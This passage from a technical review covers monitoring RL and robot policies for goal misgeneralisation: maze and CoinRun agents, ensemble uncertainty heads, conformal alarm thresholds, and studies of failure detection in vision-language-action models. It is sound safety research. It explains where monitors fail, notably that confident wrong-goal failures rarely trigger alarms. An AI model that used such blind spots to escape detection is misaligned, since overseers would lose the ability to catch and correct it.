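An agent that has learned two goals might go back and forth between them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that can be used to investigate this. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

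Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4%, using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and both the straight-line and path distances from the split to the cheese. The choice therefore depends at least partly on the maze.

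The researchers also found 11 channels, or grids of internal values, in the network that track the cheese's position. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most probable action at the split changed in 40% of cases. It changed in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 values was often enough to send the agent to another part of the maze.

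These results suggest that an agent with two goals in one network usually chooses between them rather than wavering, but the evidence is incomplete. In some mazes, the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and the main statistics record where it ended up, not how often it turned round.

In a follow-up post, Peli and Alex, two members of the team, confirmed that the agent is more likely to get the cheese when the path to it is short. A choice could therefore reinforce itself, because each step towards the cheese shortens the path and strengthens the cheese's pull, while each step away weakens it. They also found weaker evidence that straight-line distance has its own effect. This could make the agent turn back, because the path to the cheese may first lead away from it, weakening the pull. Both mechanisms are inferences from the statistics.

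Peli and Alex weakly suspect that the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze. They point out that data from the splits alone can't settle this, because detecting a change requires data from more than one position in the same maze. The agent's action probabilities at every position would be better evidence. A monitor could likewise check whether the preferred goal stays the same from step to step.

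### A test that needs only behaviour

The agents-and-devices test compares the two probabilities in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. The first, p_agt(τ), is calculated on the assumption that the agent has a goal, and the second, p_dev(τ), on the assumption that it has none. The test needs no ensemble heads or access to the network.

The constructed agents in the corridor show how this works. Allow two equally likely goals, the coin and the wall, and assume that an agent with a goal moves towards it with probability 0.95. For simplicity, let the only rule without a goal be to move left or right with equal probability. For ten moves to the right, the calculation is

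p_agt = ½ · 0.95¹⁰ + ½ · 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

p_dev = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The explanation with a goal makes these moves about 300 times as probable as the explanation without one, and almost all of its support comes from the wall. For the dithering agent, which makes five moves each way, p_agt is 0.95⁵ · 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00000024, and the explanation without a goal makes the moves about 4,000 times as probable. For the pacing agent, the two explanations are nearly equally good after ten moves, but each further step to the right nearly doubles the support for a goal.

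Langosco and colleagues tried the full test in a small grid world where any accessible cell could be the goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal, both when it went to the goal's new position and when it wrongly went to the old one. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else, the probability was 0.07.

The test can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one by itself, but it also gives a probability for each possible goal, and a developer can compare the most probable goal with the intended one. This comparison can reveal a wrong goal that all the heads in an ensemble share, so the test complements the ensemble.

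The test is hard to compute and requires a model of how an agent would pursue each goal. It also needs enough steps to tell the explanations apart, and the agent may have made an irreversible mistake by then. The basic version assumes that the agent has one goal for the whole trajectory. An agent that followed one goal for a long time and then switched to another could look as if it had none, so a monitor should repeat the test over shorter windows.

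### Combining uncertainty with progress

The table below combines within-head uncertainty, disagreement and progress. It draws on the evidence and the worked examples, but none of the studies tested it as a whole. "High" means high compared with normal runs on familiar levels, and "progress" means steady movement towards any plausible goal over the window.

| Within-head uncertainty | Disagreement | Progress | Most likely explanation | What to do |
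|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | Competent behaviour, or a wrong goal that all the heads share | Check the destination using evidence from outside the heads |
| Low | High | Yes | The agent has committed to one of several answers that fit the training data | Have a person check the goal before any irreversible step |
| High | Low | Yes | A harmless tie, or a choice that hardly matters | Let the agent continue |
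| High | High | Yes | An unfamiliar situation that the agent is coping with so far | Watch closely and limit risky actions |
| Low | Low | No | A confident loop if there are many reversals, otherwise an obstacle or an unreachable goal | Break the loop, or stop the agent and inspect |
| Low | High | No | Dithering between conflicting answers | Have a person choose, then hold the agent to that choice |
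| High | Low | No | Dithering because each head is undecided | Hold the agent to one choice for several steps |
| High | High | No | An unfamiliar situation in which the agent is lost | Hand over control |

The explanations that involve dithering also require reversals or revisits, because an agent can stand still for other reasons. These explanations are more reliable if the heads control the agent. If the heads only monitor a separate policy, an operator should check the policy's own action probabilities before blaming conflicting goals.

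## Thresholds, error rates and tests on trained policies

A monitor raises an alarm when the policy's uncertainty score exceeds a chosen threshold. The usual way to choose it is to run the policy on familiar levels, record the uncertainty scores of successful runs, and set the threshold near the top of their range.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold based on single steps produces too many alarms. Suppose a designer uses the 99th percentile of all the step-by-step scores in normal runs. Each normal step then has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a normal episode of 100 steps would be

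1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be many times 1%. It is better to give each episode one score, such as its maximum, and take the percentile over episodes.

Split conformal prediction is a version of this method that comes with a guarantee. The designer collects the scores of N successful runs that played no part in building the monitor, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th as the threshold, where

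k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and α = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It sets off an alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, and the chance of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than N, and no score in the list is high enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

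The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which here means that the new run is no more likely than the old ones to have an unusual score. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If new levels have a different background, every run on them might score above the threshold, including successful ones. Even without a shift, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

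The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. For failure detection, it is the chance that a failure scores higher than a success, so a value below 0.5 means failures tend to get lower scores. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. If a shift adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but all runs may exceed the old threshold.

### One alarm and two kinds of failure

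A hypothetical monitor runs on 1,000 episodes. It flags 10% of the confident failures and 80% of the dithering ones, and falsely flags 5% of the successes.

| Type of episode | Episodes | With an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident failure | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Dithering failure | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Success | 900 | 45 | 855 |

The monitor raises 90 alarms, half of them correct. It catches 45% of all failures and clears 95% of the successes, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. But 45 of the 55 failures it misses are confident. Its balanced accuracy would be 87.5% if all the failures were dithering and 52.5%, barely above chance, if all were confident.

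The absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence against confident failure. Confident failures make up 5% of all episodes and 4.9% (45/910) of those without an alarm. For dithering, the share falls from 5% to 1.1%.

The pooled result also depends on the mix of failures. With 10 confident failures and 90 dithering ones, the same monitor would catch 1 + 72 = 73% of them, though nothing about it had improved. AUROC behaves in the same way. If w is the share of failures that are confident, then

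pooled AUROC = w · AUROC(confident) + (1 − w) · AUROC(dithering)

Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.5 for confident failures and 0.95 for dithering ones. Its pooled AUROC is 0.73 if the two are equally common and 0.91 if only a tenth of the failures are confident. A score with a published AUROC of 0.9 may therefore detect confident misgeneralisation no better than chance.

The monitor's alarms are less reliable when failures are rare. If only 10 episodes in 1,000 failed, five of each kind, it would raise an average of 4.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

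### Early tests on game-playing and simulated agents

Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2022) compared several uncertainty methods on agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used four simulated walking or swimming robots and four Atari games. Most of the methods produced four sets of predictions, using four complete networks, one network with four fixed masks (Masksembles), or one network run four times with random units switched off each time (dropout).

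The researchers then measured how well disagreement distinguished unfamiliar states from familiar ones. For the robots, they created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or the size of body parts. For the games, they took screens from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached. The table gives the AUROC for the games.

| Measure | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | Berzerk | Space Invaders |
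|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles, disagreement about actions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Dropout, disagreement about actions | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Four networks, disagreement about actions | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of the average, best method | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Entropy detected unfamiliar states no better than chance, but disagreement between masked versions of one network helped detect them in at least three of the games. This supports the case for an ensemble head, but policies don't always fail in unfamiliar states, and the study did not test whether disagreement predicted failures.

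The poor results for four complete networks are weak evidence about ensembles in general, because those networks had barely learned to play. They scored 123 in Seaquest, compared with 3,899 for an ordinary agent. PPO is meant to learn from the current policy's own behaviour, but each network also trained on the experience of the other three. Bykovets and colleagues think this stopped the networks from settling on good policies. When they trained the networks separately, the disagreement between value estimates had an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.34 on the four tasks they tried, so it was usually lower in unfamiliar states. Separately trained agents visit different states, so a state familiar to one may be new to another. Heads that all learn from the record of one finished policy should avoid this problem, though the study didn't test such heads.

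Disagreement also rose in a state where it didn't matter. The simulated four-legged "ant" starts each episode in mid-air, and the value estimates differ considerably there, even though one action is about as good as another until it lands.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four criteria for uncertainty estimates. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in one environment and be higher in very different environments. An agent that chooses actions by sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster, and cope better with changes, than one that samples from the randomness of outcomes.

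The researchers tested four methods on deep Q-networks in three small control tasks. To create an unfamiliar environment, they replaced the agent's observations with random noise. Dropout and ensembles of complete networks detected the noise poorly, even though it was unrelated to the task. Two methods that compare a state's features with those seen in training detected it very well. Only one of the four, a network that estimates how common such features were in training, gave lower uncertainty estimates as training went on. Prior functions might have helped the ensembles, but the paper describes none.

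### Tests on robot policies

More recent tests use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many of these models generate continuous movements from random noise without giving a probability for each action, so a monitor can't calculate the entropy directly from their output.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, obtain several predictions by slightly changing a trained model's weights. If W₀ is one of the original weight matrices, the k-th altered version is

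W_k = W₀ + (σ/√d) · A_k · B_kᵀ

where A_k and B_k are narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the matrix, and σ sets the size of the change. Using narrow matrices saves storage. The original model and four altered copies each plan a movement from the same starting noise. The uncertainty is the variance between their plans, averaged over the last five planning steps, and the robot carries out only the original model's plan. A conformal threshold from 50 successful runs turns this score into an alarm.

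The method takes five passes through the model, so it needs more compute to run than an ensemble head. However, it changes the part of the model that interprets the images and instruction, which would serve as the trunk for an ensemble head. It can therefore reflect some uncertainty in the trunk, though only close to one trained solution.

Lee and Har tested this on π0.5, a large robot policy, in 6,000 simulated runs of household tasks. They moved objects, changed the scene, or altered the objects' appearance. They compared their method with four others:

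- the distance from the model's current features to clusters of features from successful runs
- random network distillation, which trains a small network to copy a fixed random network on familiar features and treats copying errors as a sign of novelty
- the variance between movements that one unaltered model plans from different starting noise
- the entropy of the robot hand's positions in those planned movements

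Random network distillation and the entropy measure come from FIPER, a failure monitor from 2025. Lee and Har tested the two scores separately, so their results don't show how well FIPER works as a whole. They did not use SAFE, another 2025 detector, as a baseline. SAFE must be trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, and collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box. The test used a black cup, and 20 of the 50 runs failed.

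| Method | Simulation: AUROC | Simulation: balanced accuracy | Real robot: AUROC | Real robot: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to familiar features | 0.625 | 56.8% | 0.822 | 73.3% |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 63.0% | 0.948 | 90.8% |
| Entropy of planned positions | 0.843 | 70.6% | 0.716 | 72.5% |
| Variance of planned movements | 0.814 | 71.2% | 0.803 | 80.0% |
| Altered weights | 0.866 | 76.0% | 0.862 | 82.5% |

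Altering the weights gave the best average in simulation, but only by a small margin over the entropy measure. Each of the two methods had the highest AUROC on five of the 12 sets of tasks. On the real robot, random network distillation did clearly better than both, and it needs only one pass through the large model. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when a robot has just one task in a fairly constrained setting.

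The thresholds carried over less well than the rankings. On one set of tasks with altered scenes, distance to familiar features had an AUROC of 0.948 but a balanced accuracy of 68.2%. The alarm either caught fewer than 40% of the failures or cleared fewer than 40% of the successes.

The method requires no further training, but it needs some failures for tuning, as the researchers chose σ using labelled successes and failures under familiar conditions. The best σ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40. Using more altered copies helped only slightly, as the average AUROC was already 0.852 with one.

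Lee and Har pooled all failures, but one of their examples looks like confident misgeneralisation. The robot correctly picked up a bowl, then put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. The score passed the threshold before the robot failed, which is encouraging but is only one example. On another set of tasks with moved objects, 79% of the runs failed and the method's AUROC was only 0.640.

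### Cheap heads against a full ensemble

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a full ensemble instead. One policy turns noise into a movement, and at each intermediate point a second policy calculates the direction it would have taken. The difference between their directions measures disagreement. Comparing the policies at the same points avoids mistaking a difference in starting noise for disagreement about the task.

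Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether the second policy was necessary. They attach small heads to one finished policy, but these heads don't predict actions. Each one measures how far the policy's current features are from those of its training demonstrations. With a single training example, the uncertainty is

u = 1 − s²/(1 + λ)

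where s is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 with distance and λ is a small constant. If λ is 0.001, the uncertainty is about 0.001 at the training example, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and 1 far away. The full formula does the same for thousands of examples at once.

On a standard set of ten simulated household tasks, these heads performed about as well as an ensemble of two policies at ranking tasks by failure rate and at choosing which situations to hand over to a stronger policy. They scored situations up to about 50 times faster. The results support using a low-compute head to measure novelty, but they are not evidence for measuring disagreement between several action heads.

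Keller and colleagues also found that the usual tests mainly reward a score for recognising which tasks the training data covered poorly. A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs on an easy task and in 10 of 100 on a hard one. A score that is always 0 on the easy task and always 1 on the hard one has a pooled AUROC of

0.9 · 0.9 + ½ · (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9) = 0.90

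The first term is the chance that the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one. The rest is half the chance of a tie. But within either task, the score doesn't help predict which run will fail.

The researchers tested the heads within tasks by altering the camera image, the instruction or the robot's state. Heads that read only one type of input could show which type was unfamiliar. Heads that read the combined features could also detect new combinations of familiar inputs. Moving the coin in CoinRun creates such a combination, since the coin and the platforms are familiar and only their arrangement is new. But the heads could detect it only if the policy's features included the coin.

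Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, use even less computation by measuring how far a single policy's process for generating movements departs from an ideal pattern. They report that this score identifies failing runs well before the end and matches or beats more computationally demanding methods that resample movements or need extra training. An ensemble head for this type of policy therefore has to compete with measures that add almost no computation.

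### An ensemble on the moved coin

The most direct evidence on confident misgeneralisation comes from an unpublished 2026 study by Czempin and colleagues, a follow-up to the CoinRun work by Trinh and colleagues. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises the study. The agent had learned to run to the wall. Once it asked for help, an expert took over for the rest of the episode.

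The baseline was an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask the expert for help. If it asked in 30% of levels, its average reward would be 30% of the way from the unaided agent's to the expert's. Neither an ensemble nor the anomaly detector Deep-SVDD beat this baseline. Plaut does not specify whether the ensemble's members shared a trunk.

Two simpler rules did best. Under one, the policy requested help when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. Under the other, it requested help with a fixed probability at every step. In the earlier study, where the expert helped for only one step at a time, low action probability was a poor signal because it mostly occurred at the wall. The results probably differ because handover was permanent here, so an expert who took over at the wall could still go back for the coin.

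Plaut points out that asking at random at every step works only because running to the wall does no harm. The longer an episode lasts, the more likely the agent is to have missed the coin, and the more chances it has had to ask. If touching the wall killed the agent, many of those requests would come too late. He suggests this change to the game for future work.

### A test that would separate the failures

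No study seems to have reported confident and dithering failures separately for an ensemble head. A test could start with CoinRun policies that have learned to run to the wall, because researchers know the shortcut and can move the coin. These policies may rarely dither, so the test should also include mazes with two equally distant exits.

The researchers would label each episode from the agent's movements before anyone saw the uncertainty scores. An episode would count as a confident failure if the agent missed the coin while making steady progress towards the wall. It would count as dithering if the agent kept reversing or revisiting places without progress towards any goal. Deaths and collisions with obstacles would go into a separate category, since putting them in either group would make the result less clear.

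The test would compare several monitors on the same episodes:

- five heads on the policy's frozen trunk
- five heads with a separate trunk, trained to disagree
- five full networks
- the policy's own entropy and highest action probability
- the distance between current features and training features
- random alarms, both at the start of an episode and at each step

The researchers would set each monitor's threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs on held-out original levels. They would then report its false alarm rate on the altered levels, its detection rate for each kind of failure, and how often it warned before the agent passed the coin. Because a monitor could detect both kinds of failure well without distinguishing them, a second AUROC, calculated only on failed episodes, would show whether the measures separated dithering from confident misgeneralisation.

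Training a probe to detect the coin from the trunk's features would help explain the results. If the probe failed and only the monitors with their own trunks gave early warnings, the policy's features would be the likely problem. If the probe succeeded but the heads still agreed, they would probably have learned the same shortcut. If even five full networks agreed, sharing a trunk could not be the main cause of the agreement.

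The test would need many episodes and several independently trained policies. With 50 confident failures, a measured detection rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which falls to 1.3 points with 500. But more episodes from one policy wouldn't show how much the result depends on that policy's random seed. The choice of heads matters too. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small ensembles kept the disagreement signal on average, but that their AUROC varied more between random selections of members. Those ensembles predicted the results of actions, but action heads could have the same problem, so the test should use several sets of heads trained on each policy.

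### Responding to an alarm

Whether an alarm is useful depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that asking for help always prevents a failure. The agent should then ask if

chance of failure > cost of asking / cost of failure

In the hypothetical 1,000 episodes, the chance of failure is 50% after an alarm and 55/910, or 6%, without one. If a failure is ten times as bad as a request, the agent should ask when the chance of failure is above 10%, so it should ask only after an alarm. If a failure is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 2%, and the agent should ask in every episode. A weak monitor can therefore stop being useful as failures become more serious.

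Committing to one choice is the natural response to dithering, and it can make a large difference. In a swimming task tested by Bykovets and colleagues, one randomly chosen member of a separately trained ensemble earned an average reward of 171, while the four members acting together earned 0.4. The members had learned different ways to swim, and combining their actions produced incoherent movement. The difference was much smaller in the other three tasks. The experiment compared ways of using an ensemble, so it doesn't show that commitment would help a single policy that dithers.

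Exploration makes sense when the agent can safely learn which answer is right. Charpentier and colleagues trained all their agents the same way, then varied how they chose actions in altered environments. Agents that followed one sampled version of their model earned clearly more reward than those that sampled from the predicted randomness of outcomes. This comparison was between two kinds of sampling, so it is not evidence that an agent should explore instead of committing to its best estimate.

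Asking for help is the safer response when the heads favour different goals, provided that the helper is better. Keller and colleagues count the stronger policy's real results after a handover, including its failures, so a badly chosen handover can lower the score. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar its situation is to earlier ones, and that what it learned still applies in similar situations. A moved coin may violate the second assumption, because the screen looks almost the same but the right action may have reversed.

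If no helper is available, the agent can stop or switch to a safe fallback. Plaut reports an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Another language model assigned the scores, and no comparison prompt asked for caution without mentioning quitting. The models decided for themselves when to quit, so the experiment did not test how well an uncertainty alarm would work as the trigger.
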